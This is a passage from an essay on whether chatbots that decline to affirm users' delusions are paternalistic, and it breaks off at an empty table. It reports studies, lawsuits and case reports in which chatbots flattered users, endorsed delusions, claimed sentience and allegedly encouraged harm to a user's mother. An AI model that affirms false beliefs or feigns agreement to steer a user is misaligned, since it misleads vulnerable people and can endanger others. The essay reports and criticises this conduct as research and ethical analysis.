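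An honest chatbot can't affirm the belief, but it doesn't have to bring the subject up. If the man wants help writing a polite letter asking his neighbours to stop, the chatbot can draft it in his voice without asserting anything itself, so anyone who thinks it should refuse needs a reason other than honesty.

### The case for calling it paternalistic

A protective motive isn't enough by itself to make a refusal to agree an interference. Critics of these refusals can point first to the motive, since developers, as Moore and colleagues noted, added restrictions to address mental health and were therefore thinking of users' welfare. But a friend can criticise your business plan purely out of concern for you without interfering.

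The critic's better argument is that the user chose this tool and may pay for it every month. Suppose you hire a translator for an angry letter and he leaves out the insults because he thinks you will regret them. He has interfered with what you were doing, for your own good and without asking. A chatbot interferes in the same way if the man asks it to sort his log by time of day, which it would do for anyone else, and it refuses because he might take the result as encouragement. That is paternalistic on a distrust account, and arguably on Dworkin's too if the man has paid for the service.

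Confirming a belief is a different kind of service. Paying an accountant entitles you to careful work on your books, but not to be told you made a profit. Likewise, the man can reasonably expect the chatbot to read his log and tell him what it finds, but he isn't entitled to a particular finding.

The remaining argument, about scale, doesn't show that a refusal is an interference, though scale does make mistakes more serious. Futurism's *Disturbing Messages Show ChatGPT Encouraging a Murder, Lawsuit Alleges* reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If one friend won't hear you out, you can try another, but a single company's rule applies to all those users at once, and its competitors may adopt similar rules. Even so, having many customers doesn't oblige a company to agree with them.

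A woman whose former husband really has put tracking software on her phone may send a first message that sounds a lot like the router message. If only one user in 100,000 made a true claim of this kind in a given week (an invented figure), that would be 8,000 people. They need a chatbot that asks what they have noticed and tells them how to check, not one that believes them at once. A chatbot that treated every such report as a symptom would deny them information they have a strong claim to, which is close to one of Dworkin's clear cases. The scale of these services is therefore a good argument for discussing strange claims, but not for affirming them without grounds.

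### Six responses

A chatbot that doesn't sincerely agree with the man can respond in very different ways. The entries in the table apply if its developer is acting for the man's good.

| Response | What the chatbot might write or do | Is it paternalistic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding assent | "I have no way of confirming that." | No, unless it conceals an assessment to spare him |
| Disagreeing | "I don't think so. The lights blink whenever any device uses the connection." | No, unless the reasons become pressure |
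| Changing the subject | "How have you been sleeping?" | Somewhat, if it depends on his not noticing |
| Ending or locking the conversation | It closes the conversation and won't let him continue it. | Yes, though usually mildly |
| Alerting another person | It tells his sister that he plans to stop his medicine. | Yes, unless he agreed beforehand |
| Feigning agreement to steer him | "Yes, they are signalling. Your tablets block the signal, so keep taking them." | Yes |

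A chatbot deprives the user of nothing by withholding agreement or by disagreeing, and honesty supports both responses. Withholding agreement becomes questionable only when the chatbot says "I can't say" and this is untrue. If the developer has trained the chatbot to treat the user's story as false and to hide this from the user, the chatbot resembles a doctor who avoids naming a diagnosis that she thinks would upset the patient.

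Dworkin's discussion of nudges applies to a chatbot that changes the subject. A nudge influences choices without forbidding anything or changing the incentives much. In one experiment, a painting of eyes above an office coffee pot led more workers to pay for their coffee, though most hadn't noticed it or hadn't connected it with paying. Dworkin suggests that a hidden nudge limits a person's autonomy if, once she knew of it, she would reject its influence and it would stop working. This will often be true of a covert change of subject. If the man realised that the questions about his sleep were meant to get him off the topic, he would probably go straight back to the router. The chatbot could instead pursue the same aim openly, and give him a reason he can dispute, by writing, "I'd rather not go through the log again, because I don't think it shows anything."

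Locking the conversation takes away a service he may be paying for and perhaps the use of a record he has built up over weeks. A company can have other reasons to do this, such as abusive messages. If it does so for the man's good and against his wishes, all of Dworkin's conditions hold and the company needs a justification. A soft paternalist would then ask which dangerous, non-voluntary choice the lock prevents. The lock prevents him from talking, which is usually voluntary enough, but he can still stop taking his tablets. The company would therefore need evidence that the conversation itself was doing him serious harm.

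Alerting someone is a much larger step. The man told the chatbot about his plan and didn't tell his sister, and once she knows, nobody can take the information back. She may call a doctor or the police, and he may end up in hospital against his will. Under Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism, such a step is permissible only if the man's choice is both dangerous and not voluntary enough. It would be different if he had named his sister in advance as someone to contact. Cholbi mentions psychiatric patients who consent while well to treatment they may resist when ill, and he thinks their consent means the treatment isn't paternalistic, even if it involves force.

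Feigned agreement is the only one of the six responses that tells the man what he asked to hear. It is also paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions, because it is a lie told for his own good. Cholbi's account explains why this kind of lie is worse than some others. He imagines a mother who wants her adult son not to drink. She could hide a hard-drinking friend's phone call inviting him out, or she could exaggerate the dangers of alcohol. If the son has already decided not to drink, hiding the call only helps him carry out his decision. Exaggerating the dangers distorts how he weighs his options, which Cholbi considers the more serious intrusion. The lie about the tablets is of this second kind, because it gives the man a false reason for taking them.

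Prescribing placebos raises the same difficulty. Dworkin observes that the patient may be better off, but that the doctor has distorted the patient's reasoning. A placebo needn't make the illness worse, whereas a "yes" about the router may strengthen the delusion. A soft paternalist would also want the lie to end once the man understands his situation, but the lie works only while he misunderstands it.

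### Harm to other people

The discussion so far has considered risk only to the man himself, but other people can be harmed too. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself at their home in Connecticut. A lawsuit blames OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for both deaths. According to Futurism, the suit alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he wasn't crazy, that he had survived ten assassination attempts, and that his mother was watching him as part of a plot. It also alleges that OpenAI's executives knew the chatbot was defective before they released it. These are one side's claims, and even if the messages are genuine, a court would still have to decide whether they contributed to the killing.

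If the allegations are true, the strongest reason not to affirm Soelberg's beliefs was the risk to his mother, who hadn't consented to it. A reply that supports an accusation against her could endanger her even if his choices were fully voluntary, so Feinberg's test doesn't apply. Even a hard antipaternalist can object to such a reply, because the objection is about harm to someone else.

The same reason applies, with less force, to the man with the router, because his belief is also about identifiable people. A chatbot that tells him his neighbours are signalling to him may put them at some risk. That risk may often be small, since the acts that Wessely and colleagues' patients reported mostly affected the patients themselves, but it depends on what the person believes and what he says he will do. The amateur physicist with a theory of gravity accuses nobody, so a company couldn't justify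 locking his conversation by citing the Soelberg case.

A company that stops its chatbot from misleading people can also say it is avoiding harm to them, which isn't paternalistic. In variant B, the man is giving up his medicine partly because a chatbot told him something false. Preventing that is like a pharmacist taking care not to mislabel a bottle because she doesn't want to harm her customers.

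### A legal duty on providers

A law forbidding companies to let their chatbots affirm delusional beliefs would restrict the companies in order to protect users, including some who had asked for agreement. In his 1972 article, Dworkin called this kind of restriction impure paternalism, because it restricts people other than those it protects. A ban on making cigarettes is another example, since it limits manufacturers for the sake of smokers. A seat-belt law is pure paternalism because the people it restricts are the same people it protects.

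Stopping a manufacturer from poisoning the air also protects people from harm, but nobody calls it paternalism. Dworkin explains that the people downwind can't avoid the harm, whereas smokers can choose to avoid theirs, so the harm from cigarettes requires their active cooperation. The cigarette maker can at least reply that no one is complaining. Dworkin thinks impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than pure paternalism, because some of the people who lose liberty don't lose it for their own good.

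American officials have already asked for something close to such a duty. In December 2025 a group of state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) wrote to thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), 42 of them signed. They asked the companies to commit to sixteen safeguards by January 16, 2026. They also warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing laws, though the letter itself isn't a law.

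The safeguards raise different questions about paternalism. In their letter, the attorneys general ask for permanent on-screen warnings and for notices to users who may have seen harmful outputs. By Dworkin's reasoning about interest rates, these aren't paternalistic, because they only give people information. The attorneys general also call on companies to recall products whose dangerous outputs they can't control. A recall would take the product away from adults who understood the risk and still wanted it, so it would be impure paternalism insofar as it was for their benefit. Companies are also asked to publish a protocol on whether and when they will report conversations about self-harm, illegal drug use or threats of violence to professionals, the police or parents. Reporting a threat protects other people, but reporting an adult's plan to harm himself needs a paternalist justification.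 Several other safeguards concern children, and even Mill accepted paternalism toward children.

The attorneys general describe these outputs as "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and say they impair people's autonomy, rather than presenting their demands as paternalism. This is a reasonable description of variant B. The man thinks the chatbot has examined his log, so he hasn't knowingly cooperated in anything, and a rule that protected him would be more like a law against fraud than a ban on cigarettes.

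The description fits less well when the user knows what he is getting. The letter uses "delusional" to describe outputs, not users. It defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, and includes outputs in which a chatbot presents itself as human, such as one that claimed to be real and to be blushing. Some people believe such claims, and the letter cites the death of a 76-year-old man whom, according to a Reuters headline, a flirtatious chatbot had invited to New York. But an adult who knows he is talking to a program may enjoy a character that blushes. A law that took this away from him for his own good would restrict the company for the sake of a willing customer, as a ban on cigarettes does.

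## What studies show about how these beliefs form

Variant B of the router example assumes that a chatbot can mislead a man who reasons normally. If chatbots can do this, some users with delusional beliefs make non-voluntary choices only because of ignorance. If chatbots mislead only people who are already ill, impairment is the more likely explanation. Researchers have studied chat logs, a mathematical model, the chatbots themselves and hospital records. Nobody designed these studies to separate ignorance from impairment, so we have to work out what each one implies.

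### Nineteen people's conversations

The most detailed evidence about the conversations comes from Moore and colleagues' study of 19 users. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they advertised for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and obtained more logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for such users. They kept only legible English logs that showed signs of delusion, which left 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. Nine users had worked on pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light; nine had discussed whether AI is sentient; and three felt that someone was watching them.

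The team wrote 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do, and used one of Google's language models to apply them to every message. The model flagged delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of chatbot messages. It flagged markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages according to the paper's text, but more than 70% according to a chart caption. These markers range from telling users that their ideas have grand significance, which happened in 37.5% of chatbot messages, to summarising what a user has just said, which a good therapist also does.

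The model's labels are only moderately reliable. The researchers checked 560 messages by hand and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. For one code, whether the chatbot misrepresented its abilities, kappa between the model and people was only 0.08. The researchers recommend using the labels for broad statistics or as a first filter before human review.

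A bigger problem is that the study has no comparison group. To find out whether flattery helped produce these beliefs, we would need logs from similar people who used the same chatbots as heavily and didn't become deluded. Their chatbots may have flattered them just as much. The same problem affects the finding that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who would have talked for hours anyway may be more likely to send them.

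The logs contain some evidence that users were ignorant about the chatbot itself. All 19 users took it to be sentient, and in all but one log it claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. One participant began by using it to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. Someone who thinks a conscious being with special insight has confirmed his theory is badly mistaken about his source. But the logs can't establish that he believed this because the chatbot told him so, since he may have already held the belief.

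They reveal less about impairment, because the researchers had no official diagnoses.

Dohnány and colleagues tried to observe the feedback between user and chatbot more directly by simulating it. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, another played the chatbot, and they discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is decent evidence that a language model adapts to paranoid messages, but the study can't show whether a person would also have become more paranoid, because no people took part.

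### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user who is an ideal Bayesian. She starts with some confidence in a claim and, whenever she receives evidence, changes that confidence by exactly the amount probability theory requires. The simulation leaves out human weaknesses such as tiredness, loneliness and susceptibility to praise.

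Each round of the simulated conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion. The more confident she is in the false view, the more often she voices it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. If it is impartial, it picks one at random. If it is sycophantic, it picks, or makes up, whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced.
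4. The user revises her confidence, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

The revision in step 4 is easiest to follow in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false).

In the simulations, a fact that favours the false belief turns up 60% of the time if that belief is true and 40% of the time if it isn't. A report of such a fact therefore multiplies the odds that the belief is true by 1.5, and a report of a fact against it divides them by 1.5.

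Suppose the man with the router starts at even odds. Every evening there are two facts to learn: whether the lights flickered as his neighbours came home, and whether the connection dropped as they went to bed. A "yes" to either slightly favours his suspicion. His chatbot never lies, but it reports a "yes" whenever it has one, because he voices the suspicion every evening. Here are five invented evenings:

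| Evening | The two facts | What the chatbot reports | His odds | His confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes, no | Yes | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | Yes, no | Yes | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | No, no | No | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | Yes, no | Yes | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 5 | Yes, yes | Yes | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

Five of the ten facts favoured his suspicion and five counted against it, so someone who heard all ten would still be 50% confident in it. He is 77% confident, although every report was true and he drew the right conclusion from each. His only mistake was to treat the reports as a fair sample of the facts.

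As the user grows more confident in a suspicion, a chatbot that selects facts to agree with him reports more facts that favour it, which can raise his confidence further. In the simulated world the suspicion is false, and each fact has a 40% chance of favouring it. An impartial chatbot therefore reports a favourable fact 40% of the time, whatever the user says. A chatbot that always selects from two facts does so 64% of the time when the user voices the suspicion, because only one of the facts has to favour it. When he voices the ordinary explanation, the figure is 16%, because both have to. At 50% confidence he voices each view half the time, so the average is still 40%. The average rises with his confidence because he voices the suspicion more often. On these figures it passes 50% when he is about 71% confident, and beyond that point the chatbot's reports, though true, tend to strengthen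 his false belief.

Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic spiral as the user becoming at least 99% confident in the false claim within 100 rounds. A user who starts at even odds needs twelve more favourable reports than unfavourable ones to get there. They ran 10,000 simulated conversations at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened half the time with one that was always sycophantic and free to invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one response out of ten produced significantly more of them than an impartial one. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common, but they still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot.

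They also tested a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and works out how sycophantic it is as she goes along. She did much better, and if the chatbot flattered her most of the time, she noticed and discounted what it told her. But when 10% to 50% of its responses were sycophantic, she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. For her, a chatbot that chose which truths to tell was more dangerous than one that invented things, probably because selection is harder to detect.

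The first user is clearly ignorant. Like the man with arsenic in his salt shaker, she acts sensibly on a false belief, in her case about how the chatbot selects what to report. A warning would help her, but not the second user, who already knows how the selection works. If the second user acts on her conclusion, she is still ignorant because the conclusion is false, but correcting her takes evidence from outside the chatbot.

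A spiral alone doesn't prove that the user's reasoning was impaired, because the user in the model reasons soundly and still spirals. This is the best support so far for variant B, but it shows only that this can happen, and three features of the model limit how far it applies to the man with the router.

He starts at even odds, which is very high for the idea that neighbours send messages through routers. If he had started at one in a thousand, he would have needed 29 more favourable reports than unfavourable ones to reach 99%. He would also rarely have voiced the suspicion, so the chatbot would rarely have had a chance to support it. Chandra and colleagues report that a user who starts closer to the truth spirals less often, although sycophancy still makes matters worse. For a belief this odd, something else probably has to raise his confidence first, perhaps a striking coincidence, a few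 nights without sleep or the beginning of an illness.

The model also assumes that the user has no source of information besides the chatbot. A real person can ask an electrician, though someone who has stopped seeing friends may not.

The user in the model never becomes deluded by the DSM-5's definition, because her belief isn't fixed. A dozen sound pieces of evidence against it would lower her confidence from 99% to roughly where it began. The model can't explain a user whose confidence doesn't change at all when he sees such evidence.

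Real cases are more complicated than the model. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who, according to the *New York Times*, came to believe within weeks of talking to a chatbot that he was trapped in a false universe. Chat transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling, which can also happen in the model. On the chatbot's advice, he had also increased his intake of ketamine, which can itself distort perception. If that account is right, a false belief led him to do something that may well have impaired him.

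### Which chatbots still agree

Whatever happens in the user's mind, a chatbot can only mislead him in this way if it does in fact support such beliefs. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, tested how often newer models do. They took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, most of them about twenty messages long. At each point where the user had written something, they gave a new model everything up to that message and collected its reply. They then went back to the real transcript for the next message, so a model's good answer never had a chance to change the course of the conversation. GPT-5.1 judged the replies. Some of the results were:

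| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies presenting the chatbot as sentient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, an older model) | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3% | 66.2% |
| The replies users originally received | 85.4% | 81.1% |

The fall from 85.4% to 1.2% overstates the improvement. The researchers picked these passages because the original chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, endorsed the delusion only 36.7% of the time when given the same passages again. Part of the gap between 85.4% and 36.7% may also come from product features that the test left out, such as memory of earlier conversations. The fairer comparison for OpenAI's models is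 between 36.7% and 1.2%, which is still a large difference.

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in 18.5% of replies. A model can also refuse to endorse a delusion but encourage the user in other ways. In passages chosen because the original chatbot's replies contained affirmations, GPT-5.4 still affirmed or encouraged the user's views in 61.7% of its replies.

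When the researchers added 100 earlier messages to GPT-5.4's conversation history, the share of its replies with delusional content (a broader category than outright endorsement) rose by about four percentage points. Some of the original users had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, so short tests may make chatbots look safer than they are.

The team could read the intermediate reasoning text of one model, Qwen3.5. In that text, the model often justified going along with the user by classifying the conversation as creative writing or roleplay. In effect, it treated people who had reported real delusions like the novelist in variant C.

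These percentages come from one judge model, GPT-5.1, labeling conversations from 18 people, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact figures. GPT-5.1 is made by OpenAI, whose model came out best, so it would be good to repeat the comparison between companies.

The test also used a programming interface rather than the apps most people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of interface can matter a great deal. They had a language model play a trusting user who was open to strange ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. The team ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, half through the chat interface and half through the programming interface. Two assistants scored every reply by rating the strength of each instance of delusion reinforcement from 1 to 3 and adding up the ratings. ChatGPT-4o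 averaged 6.59 per turn through the programming interface, nearly twice its average of 3.57 in the chat interface. ChatGPT-5 averaged 1.06 in the chat interface.

The models' behaviour also changed within conversations and between months. One assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five turns but began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. In an August 2025 test of ChatGPT-5 through the programming interface, harmful behaviour was about ten times as strong as helpful behaviour, but in the team's October results helpful behaviour was stronger. The audit was limited because it covered only two models from 2025, with only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and its raters agreed only moderately (their scores had a correlation of 0.41).

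Neither study can show that users are impaired, because neither tested the models with real users. Both support part of the explanation by ignorance, because they show that widely used chatbots still give false confirmation, in amounts that vary with the product, the length of the conversation and the month. Users can hardly be expected to know this. Studies of people would be needed to show whether real users believe what chatbots tell them.

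### Patients seen by psychiatrists

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) described Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had been treated for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder but had never been psychotic. After 36 hours on call without proper sleep, she began using GPT-4o. Among other things, she tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. It said that a full download of his consciousness was impossible and that it could never replace him. But it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and later that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, jumping from one idea to another, and convinced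 that she could communicate with her brother.

Ignorance explains at most part of this. Ms A had worked with language models and understood well how they function. The chatbot had also given her the most important fact, that her brother wasn't coming back, and it didn't help. Her sleeplessness, prescribed stimulants and disorganised state on admission point to impairment. Her delusions cleared up within seven days in hospital, on antipsychotic medication.

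Later events make impairment even more likely. Her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. She found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep on a journey, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. According to Pierre and colleagues, this second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

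The chatbot may still have contributed the first time. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *O tânără, cadru medical, a ajuns la psihiatrie* reports that Pierre told *Live Science* the idea arose only during the night of heavy chatbot use, without any precursor. But according to his own report, she was already looking for an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find" when she started using the chatbot, so perhaps a hope became a conviction that night. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist who wasn't involved, said in the same coverage that in a single case it can be hard to tell whether a chatbot set off an episode or amplified one already forming.

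Larger reviews can't settle individual cases either, but they give some idea of the typical patient. According to Moore and colleagues, Olsen and colleagues searched a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role in their mental health. Such harm includes more than delusions, and the notes contain only what patients mentioned and psychiatrists thought worth writing down. The search shows that psychiatrists have met such patients, but not why the patients believed what they did.

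Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI, so they turned to the centre's records (Psychiatric News, *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, 2026). The resulting study was published in *JAMA Psychiatry* on October 7, 2026. The researchers searched 578,058 records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept the patients with a diagnosis of psychosis, and read those patients' records, which left 73 people (Lee, *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, 2026, in Korean).

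The researchers sorted the 73 patients into three groups. They judged that using a chatbot had made psychotic symptoms worse in 28 of them, out of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at the centre. Another 17 used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI, but nothing in their records confirmed that they had talked to a chatbot.

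Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reported that 61% of the study's patients whose symptoms a chatbot had worsened (17 of 28) were in their first episode of psychosis. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), the same was true of 17.6% of the ordinary users (three people) and 28.5% of those with delusions about AI.

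The comparison with ordinary users makes it less likely that the pattern arises only because people in a first episode are often young and young people use chatbots a lot. If that were the full explanation, first episodes should be about as common among patients who used chatbots for recipes. But the groups are tiny, and doctors may take a fuller history when someone becomes psychotic for the first time, and so hear about the chatbot more often.

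The researchers also classified what the chatbot had done in each of the 28 cases, using four roles that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed in *The Lancet*. Kommersant's report gives the results:

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amplifier | It reinforced ideas that were already distorted | 18 |
| Object | The delusion was about the chatbot | 6 |
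| Catalyst | It set off symptoms in someone who had been well | 3 |
| Co-author | It helped to build a harmful story | 1 |

The term "AI-induced psychosis", which Psychiatric News uses for these cases, therefore seems to fit only about three of them. The evidence points to impairment in most of the patients, since they were psychotic and their ideas were already distorted when the chatbot reinforced them. The man in variant A, who is in a first episode, closely resembles those patients.

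However, the study couldn't have found many people like the man in variant B, because it included only patients diagnosed with psychosis. Someone who reasons normally but was misled by a chatbot has no particular reason to have that diagnosis and may never see a psychiatrist. Lee also notes that chatbot use goes unrecorded if nobody asks about it, and that the study doesn't prove that chatbots cause psychosis.

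Clinicians disagree about how much to infer from cases outside hospitals. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous says he expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. He warns that press reports may omit a family history of schizophrenia, and that the people in them have often been staying up all night and avoiding others, which can trigger psychosis in someone genetically predisposed to it. People have long had delusions about television too, but Torous thinks chatbots are different because he can convincingly tell a patient that the television isn't talking to them, while a chatbot does reply.

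Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report, describes a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London. Morrin reviewed 20 press reports because no clinical ones existed when he began. He concluded that chatbots can validate or amplify delusional content, especially in users already vulnerable to psychosis, but that it isn't clear whether they can bring on psychosis in anyone else. He prefers the term "AI-associated delusions", partly because nobody has yet linked chatbots to other psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations. If people can acquire the delusion without the rest of the illness, that is compatible with variant B, but also with a mild or early illness.

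### Two lawsuits

Two lawsuits contain allegations about whether users could recognise their own condition. Madison reportedly asked a chatbot whether she was delusional, and it told her she wasn't. Jacquez had allegedly recognised earlier episodes of illness but not the one described in the lawsuit. Both accounts are one side's case, and a court might not accept them.

If Madison's account is accurate, she was checking whether she was ill, and the chatbot gave her a false answer to the question that might have led her to seek help. Any choice she made because she trusted that answer would be non-voluntary through ignorance. She may also have been impaired. People can be quite ill and still wonder whether they are, but her question suggests she hadn't yet lost all doubt, so an honest reply might have had some effect.

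Jacquez's account fits either explanation. The cause may have been impairment, if this episode was more severe than the earlier ones and destroyed the insight that had helped before. Or the episode may have been no more severe, but this time a chatbot kept confirming the beliefs. Knowing how Jacquez recognised the earlier episodes would help distinguish the two. If relatives had pointed them out and Jacquez had believed the relatives, a chatbot that contradicted them could explain why Jacquez didn't recognise this one.

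### Voluntariness itself

No study has measured whether these users' choices were voluntary. The researchers recorded what people wrote, how chatbots replied, or which symptoms doctors noted. A user can believe something false without acting on it. Chandra and colleagues say a user who is 99% confident might do something dangerous, such as cancel a vaccination, but their simulated user only talks.

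Researchers would have to start from a particular choice to measure voluntariness, such as a man's plan to stop taking his antipsychotic. They could ask him what he thinks the drug is for, what might happen without it, and why he wants to stop. Then they could show him how the chatbot had selected or invented its evidence, and ask again. His answers would help them tell whether he was ignorant, impaired or tired of the drug.

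Such a study would be hard to run. Researchers could hardly leave a comparison group misinformed while its members stopped taking their medicine. They would also reach many people only after recovery, when those people may not remember their reasons well.

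## How much evidence of non-voluntariness a chatbot needs

A researcher could interview the man with the router for an hour before concluding that he was ignorant, impaired or just tired of his antipsychotic. A chatbot has to answer him within seconds, based only on what he believes, wants confirmed and plans to do. Its developer has to choose a default assumption about him and decide how much evidence would justify treating him differently from anyone else.

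### Who has to prove what

Feinberg presumes that adults choose voluntarily unless something suggests otherwise. Whoever wants to interfere when the man stops his tablets therefore has to show that his choice isn't voluntary enough. The man doesn't have to prove first that he is competent.

A choice that is both dangerous and bizarre, such as John Doe raising an axe over his own hand, can reverse the presumption that the choice is voluntary. The reversal lasts only until someone finds out whether it is.

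Stopping an antipsychotic can also be dangerous, but it isn't bizarre. People stop taking these drugs for ordinary reasons, such as being unable to stay awake at work. A man who stops can usually start again a few days later, though a relapse may be harder to undo. His plan justifies a question and a warning, but it creates a much weaker presumption of non-voluntariness than the axe case does.

Feinberg's presumption concerns choices, so the man's plan should not be judged by the oddness of his belief about the neighbours, which is much odder than the plan. Asking a chatbot about a strange idea is a fairly ordinary choice. If he said he would cut the live cable to his fuse box tonight to silence the signal, that choice would itself be dangerous and bizarre, and there would be a much better case for stopping him until someone had talked to him.

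The burden of proof should fall on the developer, because it proposes the interference and can best find out how often its methods fail. The user would struggle to prove that his mind is sound. If he writes that he is fine, a suspicious reader can call this a lack of insight, and if he gets angry, the same reader can call it agitation. Grill warns about such observers, who call a choice involuntary whatever they learn. To avoid this, a developer should decide in advance which answers would end the inquiry. "My psychiatrist is taking me off it over three months" should be one of them, even though the chatbot can't confirm this with the psychiatrist.

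A chatbot needs no evidence of non-voluntariness to decline to agree with a delusion, because declining doesn't interfere with anyone, and it needs very little to ask a question. If every response required the same proof, there would be a serious objection that the requirement abandons the people who most need protection, since psychosis can take away the insight that would lead them to look for help.

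### Questions a chatbot can ask

A conversation is a poor substitute for Feinberg's tribunal, because the chatbot can't call witnesses and the user can leave whenever he likes. But the chatbot can ask questions, and a few well-chosen ones would help to tell apart the three men who might have sent the router message.

The most useful question is probably "What would change your mind?", because it tests whether the belief is fixed. The man whom a chatbot misled might say he would drop the idea if a network engineer found nothing. The man in a psychotic episode might say the engineer would be in on it. People aren't very reliable judges of their own open-mindedness, so it would be better to agree on a test. If the man expects the lights to stay still while his neighbours are on holiday, he can look, and how he interprets the result is better evidence than what he said would change his mind.

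A chatbot can ask the user whether anyone else shares his belief. His answer may show that the belief is part of his culture, and may also bring up someone he trusts. If he says that only the chatbot agrees with him, he is treating its agreement as independent evidence, and the chatbot can correct that mistake.

Questions about sleep can reveal an impairment that may pass in days. Ms A, the medical professional whom Pierre and colleagues described, became deluded twice after losing sleep. But many healthy people sleep badly. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* quotes a health information service that lists a reduced need for sleep among the symptoms of mania. So the chatbot should ask how the user feels as well as how many hours he slept. Someone who feels marvellous after two nights without sleep is more worrying than a new father who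 feels dreadful after sleeping for three hours.

The chatbot should ask separately about the man's plan to stop taking his tablets: what he thinks they are for, whether he has stopped before and what happened, and whether the person who prescribed them knows. If he answers that they make him sleepy, that he relapsed last time and that he accepts the risk, he understands his choice, whatever he believes about his neighbours. He doesn't understand it if he says that the tablets exist to block the signal. The chatbot should also ask when he means to stop and whether he intends to do anything about the neighbours, to learn how urgent the danger is and whether other people are at risk.

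Few people would put up with all these questions at once. A chatbot can ask one or two in an ordinary reply, starting with those about the medicine, where the danger is, and stop once the answers make sense.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, includes an example of such a question. A user writes that the newscasters on television can read his thoughts. In the approved reply, the chatbot asks whether there have been times when he was thinking something and the newscasters didn't mention it. This is a good question because his answer would show how he handles evidence against the belief. The reply opens less well, with "it really seems like you've noticed a strong link" between his thoughts and the news. He could easily read that out to his sister as agreement.

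Questions can also conceal disagreement. A commenter on *AI induced psychosis*, an investigation posted on the forum LessWrong, objects to training a chatbot to bring people round to its view "without the human noticing that the AI was contradicting them". The commenter compares this to therapy, but patients have usually agreed to therapy, and the man with the router has only opened an app. A chatbot can meet the objection by disagreeing first and asking afterwards: "I don't think your neighbours are doing this. What would you expect to see if it were only the router?" This avoids tricking him, though he may then stop talking and the chatbot will get no more information.

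OpenAI takes a different approach to requests that might be criminal. Its Model Spec forbids the chatbot from asking about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse, perhaps because criminals would lie. The man with the router has less reason to lie, but he still has some, since someone who has been in hospital against his will may have learnt what not to tell people.

### What each kind of evidence supports

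Most signs in a chat support either ignorance or impairment, and nearly all of them have innocent explanations.

| Evidence in the chat | What it supports | What else might explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
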